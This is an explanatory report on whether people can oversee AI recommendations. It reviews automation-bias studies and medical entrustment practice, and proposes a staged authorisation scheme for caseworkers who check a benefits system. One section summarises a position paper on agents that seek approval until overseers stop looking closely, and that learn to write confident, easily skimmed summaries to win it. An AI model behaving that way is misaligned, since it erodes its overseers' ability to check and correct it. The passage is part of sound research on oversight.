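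Experts can also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of these errors, with false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, which may mean that an AI's omissions are harder to spot than its wrong additions. That would be a problem for the caseworker, whose system tends to leave out handwritten letters. The experts also gave their own ratings, and they revised 21% of them when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. So they expressed disagreement with the wrong outputs much more often than they acted on it.

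### Years in the job and natural ability

Subject knowledge and length of service often go together, but they did not in the Australian Passport Office. Its face recognition software compares an applicant's photograph with a large database and displays the most similar faces. An officer then decides whether one of them is the applicant. A match could mean that the applicant already holds a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested three groups on this task: 24 passport officers who check such lists among other duties, seven specialist facial examiners who investigate suspected fraud, and 48 untrained students and members of the public. Each person saw 180 lists of eight faces, half of which contained the applicant, and had 18 seconds for each list.

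The specialists got 69.1% right, compared with 48.1% for the ordinary officers and 47.6% for the untrained group. The difference between the last two groups was well within chance, although the officers checked about 60 such lists on an average working day. The officers' time in the job ranged from two months to 26 years and had no significant relationship with accuracy. Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%.

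An earlier experiment without the software produced much the same result. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photographs. On a comparison task, they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their experience or training.

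White and colleagues caution that the specialists' scores may not be due to training. The passport office had no formal selection for the role at the time, but people who found they were good at it may have been more likely to stay. The specialists also worked alongside one another, discussed cases and received feedback. There were only seven of them, too few to separate these explanations.

The specialists did better mainly because they picked the wrong face less often. When the applicant's face was in the list, they wrongly answered "not there" about as often as everyone else. In fraud screening, that error lets a second passport through, so the specialists had no clear advantage in avoiding what is probably the more serious mistake. The test may also have overstated the accuracy of all three groups, because the applicant's face was in half the lists, while one estimate puts real fraud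 at one application in 400, and people tend to overlook rare targets.

White and colleagues recommend selecting staff by their performance on simulated work. Natural ability probably matters more for matching faces, where people differ widely and keep their rank from one test to another, than for disability claims, where a caseworker can learn what a consultant's letter implies. But the warning against relying on experience applies to both jobs. A caseworker who wrongly accepts a refusal may never learn of the mistake, especially if the claimant doesn't appeal, and can repeat it for years. The agency would do better to give its longest-serving caseworkers the same test as everyone else.

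### What AI courses achieve

A training course is the easiest remedy to buy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual resources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

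Three assessors marked the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average and those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Those who received sound advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received flawed advice.

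The trial shows that 20 hours of AI training, including critical evaluation, did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice. For the benefits agency, this means a certificate from such a course is weak evidence that its holder will catch errors. The trial does not show whether the training helped, because all 44 physicians had taken the course and untrained physicians might have done worse. There was also no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm done by wrong advice with the loss of the help that right advice would have given.

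Most comparisons between trained and untrained people have involved schoolchildren. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned high school seniors to a control group or to a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and reading the text did not reduce their over-reliance. Reading a text is about the weakest form of training, but it resembles the slides that many employers send to staff.

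A practical workshop did better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils who attended a two-hour session with 40 who did not. Those who attended learned how language models produce wrong answers, and they practised predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the reply and following it up. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out necessary information. The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, against 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, against 27.9% in the other group. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately, and their final scores were slightly higher (11.4 out of 20 against 10.3).

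The trained pupils were not significantly better at telling good prompts from defective ones. Clerc and colleagues suspect that the workshop mainly made pupils act on doubts they already had. The education experts with the teaching videos fell short at that same step. The result needs a second trial before anyone builds a course on it. Timetables determined which whole classes attended, so the groups may have differed from the start, and two days is too short to show a lasting effect.

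Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied a different error, in which a chatbot adopts a user's mistake and returns it as advice. Training users in AI literacy and prompting reduced the chatbot's direct copying of their wrong rankings, but their errors still appeared in its answers. A caseworker who tells an AI assistant that a claim looks weak and then asks for its opinion could have the same problem.

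Courses may also make people too sure of themselves. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than novices did. After the knee experiment, the researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all 20 denied that the AI had misled them. The French pupils' answers to a questionnaire about their views and use of AI were practically uncorrelated with their final scores (r = 0.01). If an agency evaluates its course by asking caseworkers whether they feel better prepared, they will probably say yes even if the course has not improved their performance.

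The wording of a warning can make some difference. In another experiment with a medical task, people followed fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers emphasised the AI's risk of error than when they emphasised its accuracy. Telling caseworkers that the system gets 20 recommendations in every 1,000 wrong is no harder than telling them it is 98% accurate.

### Practice with feedback, and moving to another system

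An obvious way to train people to catch wrong recommendations is to have them judge a mixture of right and wrong ones, tell them after each file whether they judged it correctly, and test them later on new files. None of the experiments above did this. The knee researchers showed their clinicians examples of AI errors but did not let them practise finding any. Medical schools have started to develop exercises to address the problem. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot that combined a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations with practice in a web application containing a chatbot.

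The best evidence for feedback is indirect. White and colleagues cite studies in which people matched faces more accurately after hearing whether their answers were right, or when they worked in groups. They also note that some recommended training methods for comparing faces did not improve accuracy. Feedback is therefore reasonable for the benefits agency to try, and easy to test. The agency could train half of its new overseers with feedback, give the other half the usual course, and compare how many wrong recommendations each group accepts and how many correct ones it overrides on new files.

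Researchers know even less about whether skill carries over from one AI system to another. The French workshop used practice tasks from subjects other than science, so its effects carried over to new tasks. But none of the researchers, including Clerc and colleagues, trained people on one system and then tested them on a second with different faults.

Some of the caseworker's skill should carry over to a new system. If she can read a consultant's letter and apply disability law, she can do so with any software. But knowing that the present system ignores handwriting will not help her with a replacement that reads handwriting well and confuses two similar illnesses. It might do harm if it leads her to check typed files less carefully. The radiologists in the mammogram study saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. A caseworker could likewise come to trust a new system in her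 first weeks with it, before she has seen any of its faults. Until someone tests directly whether skill transfers between systems, the cautious course is to repeat the part of the assessment on the system's errors whenever the system changes, without repeating the part on law and medicine.

### When no candidate could pass

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. This challenges the assumption, made in everything so far, that somebody could do the job. In Green's view, the policies also do harm by legitimising faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can point to the human in the process, the public feels safer than it should, and the agency and its supplier avoid answering for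 the results. Gaube and colleagues, who cite Green on oversight that may not be humanly possible, add that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do so. In the benefits office, a caseworker could be held responsible for a wrong refusal that she had no realistic chance of catching.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a related case about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. The person in charge of an agent has to pursue her own goal while approving individual actions and foreseeing their consequences. The agent produces plans, actions and intermediate results faster than she can meaningfully review them. It keeps asking for her approval until she stops looking closely, and her own skills fade as it does more of the work. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible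 feedback loop. If developers treat her approvals as a sign of success when they train the next version, they may end up with an agent that writes confident, easily skimmed summaries, because tired people approve those.

This is a position paper, and parts of it rest on developers' accounts of their own experience and on research into older kinds of automation. The feedback loop is plausible, but nobody has yet measured it from end to end. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a plan is already under way. To those who expect better explanations to solve the problem, they reply that tired users rarely study explanations closely and that explanations can be wrong.

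The caseworker's system is easier to oversee because it makes one recommendation per claim and then waits. Oversight would be harder if the agency let it request medical records, recalculate past payments and recover money from claimants' accounts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that stop buttons and rollbacks might not work for agents that operate at superhuman speed, and that effective oversight may be impossible where their actions are consequential and irreversible. If the system takes back money within seconds and the caseworker needs four minutes to read a file, she can't catch an error before the money is taken, however high her sensitivity to errors.

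Testing overseers is still worthwhile despite both arguments, because a test is how an agency would find out that it has this problem. Green himself wants agencies to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and treating missed ones as direct evidence of degraded judgement, which should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. Those remedies address one person's failure, but if the agency's best disability specialists also miss most of the planted errors, the fault lies in the job and retraining the caseworker won't help.

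The agency's next step depends on why they failed. Volume is the simplest cause to deal with. At four minutes a file, one caseworker can check 105 recommendations in a seven-hour day, so 1,000 recommendations a day require ten caseworkers. An agency that will pay for only three is choosing to leave most recommendations unchecked. If the cause was speed, the agency should require a pause before any irreversible action.

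If the specialists fail even with ample time, the agency can change what the overseer sees. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people used an AI assistant to check factual claims on which the AI had relatively low confidence. Showing them only the evidence the assistant had found, without its verdict, raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy was about the same as without it (64.0% against 61.5%). The knee researchers estimated from their existing readings that withholding the AI's diagnosis on the 16 riskiest of their 200 scans would have prevented 41.7% of the cases in which it misled a clinician, but reduced total errors by only 8.6%. They did not test this in practice.

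Testing answers Green's objection only if the agency will act on a bad result. An agency that lowers the pass mark until enough caseworkers pass would still be doing what he describes, even though its caseworkers were certified. A test also needs files with known answers, and for some outputs nobody can supply them. If the benefits system started predicting which claimants will recover within two years, a caseworker could check whether it had read the medical reports correctly, but neither she nor her examiner could tell on the day whether a particular prediction was right. The agency could test the system by comparing past predictions with what later happened to those claimants. But it couldn't certify anyone as able to catch wrong predictions in time, and it shouldn't count the caseworker's signature as a safeguard against them.

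## How medical training decides when a trainee may work unsupervised

A benefits agency learns from a test how a caseworker judged one set of files, but it still has to decide whether she may check the system's recommendations unsupervised next month. Teaching hospitals face a similar decision about every junior doctor, and many now use a method that Olle ten Cate, a medical education researcher in Utrecht, introduced in 2005.

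### From lists of competencies to units of work

Around 2000, medical educators in many countries turned to competency-based education, in which trainees qualify by showing defined abilities rather than by serving a fixed time. They wrote detailed lists of the competencies every physician should have. Critics objected that the lists did not translate directly into everyday practice (ten Cate and Hennus, 2024, *Entrustable professional activities and entrustment decision-making for competency-based education*). A consultant who has rated a junior doctor "good" at communication and "satisfactory" at professionalism still doesn't know whether to leave her alone with a patient. A medical licence is too broad to guide that decision, because it covers more work than any one teacher can vouch for.

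Ten Cate proposed a unit between the two, the entrustable professional activity (EPA). Ten Cate and Taylor's *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (2020) repeats the standard definition of an EPA as "a unit of professional practice that can be fully entrusted to a trainee" who has shown the competence to do it unsupervised.

An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a piece of work, whereas a competency is an ability that a person has. Removing gallbladders is an EPA. The competencies it requires include manual skill, sound judgement about whether to operate, and perhaps the ability to discuss the operation with a hesitant patient. Ten Cate and Taylor criticise lists that give "cholecystectomy" (gallbladder removal) as a competency, because the word names the job without specifying the abilities it requires. In *Entrustable professional activities versus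 competencies and skills*, ten Cate and Schumacher (2022) add that speaking Arabic is a skill, but interpreting for a patient is an EPA. A hospital relies on an interpreter's discretion and honesty as well as their Arabic.

Ten Cate and Taylor's rule of thumb is that an entrustable professional activity (EPA) produces something that "does not have to be checked again". If a supervisor always reviews a student's list of possible diagnoses before anyone acts on it, making the list is a useful exercise but not a real contribution to care. A student nurse who takes a temperature and records it without a second check has performed a very small EPA.

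Some important aims of training are not tasks that a supervisor can hand over. "Collaborating in a team", for example, has no beginning or end. Ten Cate and Schumacher suggest turning such an aim into a concrete task, such as chairing a team meeting, or making it a condition for entrusting a trainee with other tasks.

### What a full description contains

A task title such as "Managing patients with cataract" is not enough for deciding whether a trainee may work unsupervised, because two supervisors may disagree about what the task covers. Ten Cate and Taylor recommend a written description of the task in eight parts.

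The title comes first and should read like an item in a job description. It should not offer alternatives, as "Give or receive a patient handover" does, because a trainee who gains permission must be able to do both. The second part specifies what the activity includes and its limits. Some limits need not be stated. For example, an obstetric trainee who handles complicated deliveries unsupervised at a general hospital may need supervision again, at least for a while, after moving to a referral centre that takes only the hardest cases.

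The third part lists what could go wrong. For cataract patients, the list includes a torn lens capsule, a detached retina, infection inside the eye, anxiety and unnecessary cost. Ten Cate and Taylor added this part because assessors tend to think about how a refusal would affect the trainee, and they promote a struggling trainee when they lack the evidence to hold her back. The list reminds them to consider the patient. A supervisor can also use the list in a structured conversation to find out whether the trainee knows the risks and how she would handle an unusual case. Ten Cate and Taylor suggest asking, for example, "what will you do when you don't know what to do?"

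The fourth part of the description names the most important competencies, which are not always medical. In ten Cate and Taylor's example of requesting organ donation, communication and professional behaviour are necessary, but medical expertise is only useful.

The fifth part lists the knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience a trainee needs before a decision. It may include a minimum number of supervised procedures, although a count alone does not prove skill. Ten Cate and Taylor cite a colonoscopy study in which the usual rule required 140 supervised procedures before independence, but all the trainees reached a 90% success rate only after 500.

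The sixth part states what evidence a decision requires. Supervisors can watch the trainee work, discuss cases with her and review products such as discharge letters. Written tests and simulations can add to this evidence but cannot replace it. For most of the smaller activities in its clerkships, the medical school in Utrecht requires two observations and two conversations, all recent and satisfactory, before a student may work while the supervisor is outside the room.

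The seventh part gives the level of supervision expected at each stage of training. The eighth sets an expiry date for people who stop practising the activity. The date varies by activity, because some skills fade without weekly or monthly practice while others last a few years. A doctor who returns after the expiry date should either give up the activity or work under supervision until she has regained trust. The school that set the date cannot make her do so once she has graduated, so another regulator would have to enforce it.

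### The five supervision levels

The seventh part of the description uses a scale with five levels.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be present and observe | The trainee does not carry out the activity |
| 2 | Carry out the activity | Direct: the supervisor is in the room and ready to step in |
| 3 | Carry out the activity | Indirect: the supervisor is outside the room but quickly available |
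| 4 | Carry out the activity unsupervised | Distant oversight only |
| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | The trainee now provides the supervision |

A supervisor who uses this scale judges how much help the trainee needs, as she already does on every shift. She does not have to decide whether a performance was "acceptable" or "excellent", words for which every assessor has their own standard. Level 5 differs in kind from the other four because it requires the ability to watch someone else work and know when to intervene, which even a very good surgeon may lack.

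### Permission for one case and standing permission

A supervisor makes what ten Cate and Taylor call an ad hoc entrustment decision when she sends a trainee to admit a patient and arranges to review the case in the morning. The decision applies only to that patient on that night. A summative entrustment decision gives standing permission. In their example, the trainee is told: "from now on you may always see these patients on your own". Kleijer, Pool and colleagues (2026) compare a summative decision to a licence restricted to one entrustable professional activity (EPA) in *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*. Because the permission lasts, they want a team to grant it, using evidence from several supervisors and occasions. A summative decision is the medical counterpart of an agency's authorisation of a caseworker.

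Hospitals also use two kinds of rating scale that are easy to confuse. One kind, the retrospective scale, records how much help the trainee needed in a completed case. The best-known one in Canada is the O-SCORE, which runs from 1, "I had to do", to 5, "I did not need to be there". In a handbook for directors of Canadian training programmes, Cheung, Bhanji and colleagues stress that even a 5 does not authorise the trainee to do the task alone in future, since the patient may have been an easy one.

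Assessors use a prospective scale to state how much supervision a trainee should have from now on. The five supervision levels are used this way when a supervisor writes that a trainee is ready for level 3. If a competence committee records the level, the entry itself gives the trainee permission to work at that level. *“Languaging” tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment* compares this entry to an utterance that performs an act instead of describing a fact.

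The numbers on the two scales don't match. An O-SCORE of 5 corresponds roughly to level 4 (unsupervised work) on the other scale, and is not evidence that the trainee could supervise anyone else. An organisation that copied ratings from one scale to the other would wrongly rate some people as ready to supervise others.

### What supervisors weigh besides skill

Before letting a trainee work unsupervised, a supervisor has to estimate what the trainee will do with patients neither of them has met, when nobody is there to help. This takes more information than reporting what the trainee has already done. *Theoretical foundations of trust and entrustment in health professions education* (Gin, Holzhausen and colleagues, 2024) describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone whom one cannot monitor or control. The supervisor accepts a risk to the patient, so she has reason to care about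 the trainee's character.

An early study by Tara Kennedy and colleagues in 2008 found that supervisors considered trainees' knowledge and skill, awareness of their own limits, conscientiousness and truthfulness. Ten Cate and Chen (2020), in *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, combined it with later work and arrived at five qualities:

- Capability: the trainee can do this particular task, sees the wider situation and adapts when it changes.
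- Integrity: she tells the truth, admits her mistakes and puts the patient's interests first.
- Reliability: she is careful and predictable, and finishes what she has agreed to do.
- Humility: she knows her limits, asks for help and accepts feedback.
- Agency: she takes the initiative when something needs doing, even outside her strict duties.

Humility matters more for trainees than for most people whom others trust. At level 3, the supervisor can still rescue the patient, but usually only if the trainee notices that she needs help and calls. A skilled trainee who never calls may therefore be more dangerous than a weaker one who calls early. Kleijer and colleagues point out that humility can also seem to conflict with agency, since supervisors want trainees to ask for help and to act on their own initiative. The balance depends partly on the supervisor, whose decision varies with her tolerance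 of risk, the difficulty of the case, the time of day and how well she knows the trainee.

The evidence for the five qualities shows what supervisors look for when they trust someone, but not that trainees who score higher on humility harm fewer patients. It comes from 13 publications on ten studies, most of which used interviews. Ten Cate and Chen chose the publications that in their experience had contributed most to the debate, and Ten Cate had taken part in some of the studies. Supervisors also relied on weaker signs, such as a trainee's reputation, apparent confidence and level of training. An employer should be wary of such signs, because time in the job had no significant relationship with accuracy among the Australian passport officers.

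Judgements of character also leave room for prejudice. Kleijer and colleagues distinguish legitimate subjectivity, such as an experienced nurse's sense that a student is missing cues, from bias, such as a reaction to the student's accent. They cite an experiment in which examiners who had several credible sources of information changed a trainee's score after hearing one additional anecdote. They recommend training assessors and having a team make decisions, but present their model as a way of thinking about bias, not a cure for it.

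### Taiwan's expected levels

Taiwan has applied the method to a whole specialty. Its ear, nose and throat society began drafting a scheme in August 2020, settled it by June 2021 and agreed on the expected levels during a pilot in 2021 and 2022. Since 2022, 35 accredited training programmes have recorded their assessments on the same web platform. *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) lists the expected levels for 11 activities. Specialist training takes four and a half years, from the third to the seventh year after medical school.

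| Activity | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airway problems, foreign bodies, bleeding, vertigo, infections, ear diseases, diseases of the larynx and throat | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Diseases of the nose and sinuses | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Head and neck masses; sleep-disordered breathing | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Facial plastic and reconstructive surgery | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

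In the first specialty year, the trainee does everything with a supervisor in the room. By the last year, the society expects her to supervise juniors in every activity except facial surgery, which she should be able to do unsupervised. Deciding activity by activity is useful because a fifth-year trainee can be ready to treat sinus disease alone but still need a supervisor nearby for a neck tumour. A single grade for "fifth-year trainee" would hide that difference.

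After a clinical encounter, a supervisor records the activity, the setting, a level from 1 to 5 and written feedback. A single record is a poor basis for a formal decision, as Chen and colleagues confirm, so the platform collects the records in a portfolio.

Experts set the expected levels by consensus, without deriving them from data on when trainees become safe. Chen and colleagues describe the levels as reference points for the curriculum. Using them as a timetable for promotion would defeat the purpose of having supervisors judge whether each trainee is ready. Ten Cate and Schumacher report that some internal medicine residents gain new responsibilities simply because they have reached a certain stage, without their supervisors making a real decision about them.

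The Netherlands has gone further in letting the pace of training vary. According to *AAPM WGEPA Report 437* (Brunnquell, Al‐Hallaq and colleagues, 2025), 30 Dutch programmes had replaced fixed-length training with individual schedules based on EPAs by 2019, and training became three months shorter on average. This suggests that some trainees had been ready to work unsupervised before they were allowed to, but it does not by itself prove that the shorter training is safe.

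### Canada's scheme and what went wrong

Under Competence by Design, Canada's national scheme for specialist training, the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada divides training into four stages: transition to the discipline, foundations, core, and transition to practice. Each stage has its own EPAs, which become more complex with each stage.

A supervisor who observes a trainee fills in a short form with the setting, the type of patient, the complexity of the case, one overall rating and written advice. The College strongly encouraged programmes to use the O-SCORE for the rating. The supervisor coaches the trainee but does not decide whether the trainee has achieved the EPA. A competence committee makes that decision after reviewing the whole portfolio, and it also recommends whether the trainee should move to the next stage. This separation is meant to let supervisors give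 an honest low rating, such as a 2, without feeling that they are ending someone's career.

*Design and Implementation of a National Program of Assessment Model* (Cheung, Bhanji and colleagues, 2024) gives the designers' account of how this worked in practice. Several problems came from how people understood the scheme. The College had intended EPA forms to be one source of evidence among several, but in some programmes they became the only one. Specialty committees had suggested how many successful observations a trainee might need, but trainees and programmes treated these suggestions as strict requirements, which encouraged a checklist mentality.

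The College had called its rating scale an "entrustability scale", which led supervisors to think that each rating decided whether the trainee could work alone in future. This made an assessment meant to be low-stakes feel high-stakes. The College has considered the clumsier but accurate name "retrospective supervision scale" instead.

The design also had faults. Many programmes left it to trainees to request every observation, which added to their workload, harmed their wellbeing and produced fewer records, often of cases that had gone well. Cheung and colleagues now want supervisors to start observations too, and they report better results where a programme set a weekly number of observations and said who was responsible. Some entrustable professional activities (EPAs) required a supervisor to watch work that trainees do while the supervisor is on call at home. Trainees on placement in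 another specialty had assessors who didn't know the standard for the trainees' own specialty. Cheung and colleagues advise others to run a small pilot first.

This is a reflection by people who built the scheme, and it gives no figures for how common each problem was. However, they had little reason to exaggerate its faults, and Brunnquell and colleagues' summary of other Canadian research also describes the extra work. It also reports that residents and supervisors noticed better feedback and tracking of progress.

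Ten Cate and Schumacher make a more fundamental criticism that is missing from the designers' list. In Canada, a successful decision moves the trainee to the next stage but does not reduce her supervision for that activity. The EPA should mark the start of independent work, and because it doesn't, trainees understandably treat it as a box to tick. The hospital is not always to blame, because regulations may require a consultant to see every patient however good the trainee is. But if permission doesn't change how the trainee works, supervisors have little reason to think hard before granting it.

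### The objection that the numbers are not measurements

Once supervision levels have numbers, people start to average them. Touchie objects in *I have a bee in my bonnet* that the numbers show only the order of the levels and are not scores. Suppose a trainee receives a 2 for one cataract patient and a 4 for the next. The average is 3, the level at which the supervisor leaves the room, but the trainee needed the supervisor in the room for the first patient. There is also no reason to think that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

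Touchie, a clinician with long experience of high-stakes assessment, also doubts the usual ways of calculating reliability. Supervisors see a trainee with different patients on different days, so differences in their ratings need not mean that they disagree. The calculations also assume that the ability being measured stays constant, whereas trainees are supposed to improve.

Chen and colleagues treat the Taiwanese ratings as numbers and accept that this is a modelling assumption. They use the results to estimate how much evidence a portfolio should contain and do not present them as direct measures of clinical competence. That is a reasonable defence for planning, where a rough figure is better than a guess, but it would not justify promoting a trainee because her average had passed 3.5. It also does not address the point about improvement, since their ratings span nearly four years and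 their main model has no term for a trainee's progress over that time.

Kleijer and colleagues argue that two experts can see different things in the same trainee and both be right, so a committee should use the differences as information instead of averaging them away. This makes the written comments at least as important as the scores.

Touchie proposes testing the decisions instead of the scores, by checking whether a different committee with the same evidence would decide the same way. This requires no assumption about the distance between levels. A hospital could give 50 portfolios to two committees and count how often they agreed on the level of supervision. The hospital would still have to follow the trainees afterwards, because two committees can agree and both be wrong.

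## A staged authorisation scheme for AI overseers

No organisation appears to have published a scheme that authorises AI overseers in stages, as hospitals do with trainees. The five-stage scheme below is a proposal based on that hospital practice. Nobody has tested it, and its numbers are starting values for a pilot.

The nearest published idea, from *AI In Dental Education*, is to let dental students work with AI on real patients, under supervision, only after they have shown that they can do the work without it. Even then, some of their assessments would exclude AI. The proposal concerns dentists who use AI in treatment, not people whose job is to check it, but its entry condition suits the benefits agency. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) uses the word "never-skilling" for the failure to develop an essential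 skill because AI does the work. A new caseworker who saw a recommendation on every file from her first day might never learn to decide a claim, which would leave her with nothing to check the recommendations against.

### An activity description for the caseworker

The eight-part template for an entrustable professional activity (EPA) needs few changes for the benefits office. A completed template for the caseworker might read as follows.

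| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Title | Validating AI recommendations on disability claims |
| 2. Specification and limitations | The work starts when a recommendation arrives and ends when the caseworker issues a decision or refers the file. It may include reading the claim form and medical evidence, comparing them with the recommendation, accepting, correcting or overriding it, referring doubtful files, reporting repeated faults, stopping the system and recording reasons. It covers one named version of one system, for renewals and first claims based on physical illness or injury. It excludes claims based on mental illness, suspected fraud, reclaiming money already paid, and predictions about a claimant's future health. |
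| 3. Risks in case of failure | Before the decision: missing documents, handwriting that the system ignores, a backlog that shortens reading time. In the decision: a miss or a false override. Afterwards: lost income, debt if the agency reclaims a wrongful award, distress, the cost of an appeal, and a fault that continues because nobody reported it. |
| 4. Most relevant competences | Necessary: stating the system's limits, seeking independent evidence, detecting errors, leaving correct outputs alone, overriding or stopping, escalating under pressure, recording reasons. Useful: noticing patterns across cases, which the analyst also does. |
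| 5. Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | Disability law and the meaning of common medical reports. The system's purpose, known limits and error rates, and what its percentages measure. Recognising a file unlike those the system was built for. Willingness to admit mistakes, ask for help and disagree with a manager. At least 100 claims decided without the system. |
| 6. Information sources | Observed work on real files and a drill with the stop function. Discussion of recent files. Case notes, document logs, checked decisions and appeal results. Files with planted errors, and files without any recommendation. Comments from the analyst and from colleagues who handle appeals. |
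| 7. Expected stage | Every decision countersigned from the second month, a sample checked from about the fifth, unsupervised work from about the tenth. These dates are for planning staff time and promote nobody. |
| 8. Expiry | After three months without this work, she returns to having every decision countersigned. After 12 months she retakes the planted-error test even if she has worked daily. After a significant change to the system or its input forms, she drops one stage until she passes a test on the new errors. |

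An activity's title describes the work and leaves out how well anyone does it. A proposal for medical students, *Reimagining Core Entrustable Professional Activities for Undergraduate Medical Education* (2023), includes an activity called "Proficient use of health care technologies", which covers AI diagnostic tools, health records and telemedicine. Ten Cate and Taylor want an activity to have a clear beginning and end, and they advise against words that refer to proficiency. A supervisor could not hand over the use of technology in general, because she couldn't tell when it started or finished.

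The limitations in part 2 prevent permission for one system from extending to others. Ten Cate and Taylor describe how, without such limits, surgeons could use surgical robots at their own discretion after voluntary courses or coaching from other surgeons. An agency could make the same mistake by treating a caseworker who has mastered the disability system as qualified to oversee one that detects fraud.

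An authorisation covers everything in the specification, including rare tasks. The caseworker might go a year without needing to stop the system, so only a drill can show that she knows how. Several entries in part 5 come from *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical questions. Its list of clinical AI competences includes knowing a system's intended use, recognising cases outside the range it was designed for, and documenting both reliance and overrides. The review also treats institutions as partly responsible for training and credentialing, so the agency could not leave the caseworker to meet this description alone.

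The discussions in part 6 can follow the structured conversation that medical supervisors use. Its most useful question for oversight is what the caseworker would do if a file contained something unusual, because the system's next fault may be one that nobody has seen before.

### The five stages

The stages follow the medical supervision levels, with changes to suit paperwork. A caseworker can be at different stages for different case types.

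| Stage | What she may do | Evidence needed to move up | What sends her back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observes | Sits with an authorised overseer and practises on copies of closed claims. Her decisions have no effect on claimants. | She decides claims soundly without the system, explains its limits using real files, and completes the stop drill. | If she cannot decide claims unaided, she returns to ordinary claims training. |
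| 2. Every decision countersigned | Decides live claims. Nothing goes out until a senior colleague has decided the same file separately. | She passes a planted-error test with ample time, scored on misses and false overrides. The senior finds her decisions and reasons sound in each case type. | She repeatedly accepts recommendations without opening the evidence, or hides a mistake. She returns to stage 1. |
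| 3. Sample checked afterwards | Issues decisions herself and can call a senior for help. A senior checks a random sample within two working days. | She passes a second planted-error test at the normal pace and in the normal queue. Checked decisions are sound, and she still refers doubtful files in busy weeks. | She fails a planted-error test, or the sample reveals a run of similar errors. She returns to stage 2. |
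| 4. Decides alone within stated case types | Issues decisions in the case types on her authorisation. The agency keeps a small programme of spot checks and planted errors. | To become an assessor, she scores other people's work in line with a specialist panel and gives feedback that they can use. | Spot checks or planted errors reveal a decline. She returns to stage 3, or to stage 2 if claimants were at serious risk. |
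| 5. Trains and assesses others | Countersigns, checks samples, leads discussions and helps to write test files. She keeps some claims of her own. | There is no higher stage. | Her scores drift away from the panel's, or she loses her own stage 4 authorisation. She stops assessing. |

Countersigning protects claimants only if the senior decides the file before seeing the recommendation or the caseworker's decision. Otherwise the senior sees two opinions that already agree and has even less reason to read the medical report. At four minutes a file, countersigning 300 files for each new caseworker takes 20 hours of a senior's time, so an agency with ten new caseworkers would need 200 hours. An agency that doesn't have those hours could start with fewer case types, which would be safer than letting seniors sign without reading.

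Stage 3 is riskier than its medical counterpart, in which a nearby supervisor can still step in. A benefits decision has already gone out by the time anyone checks it, and most decisions will never be sampled. The agency therefore needs a way to correct a wrong refusal at once, without waiting for the claimant to appeal. The sample also has to include accepted recommendations, because a senior who checked only overrides would never find a miss, where the overseer accepted a wrong recommendation.

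One missed error should not automatically return a reviewer to an earlier stage, because even a very good reviewer might miss one wrong recommendation in five. A miss is more serious if the document log shows that she never opened the consultant's letter, or if she has missed the same kind of error before. Before moving her down, the agency should check whether her working conditions were at fault, such as a database she couldn't open.

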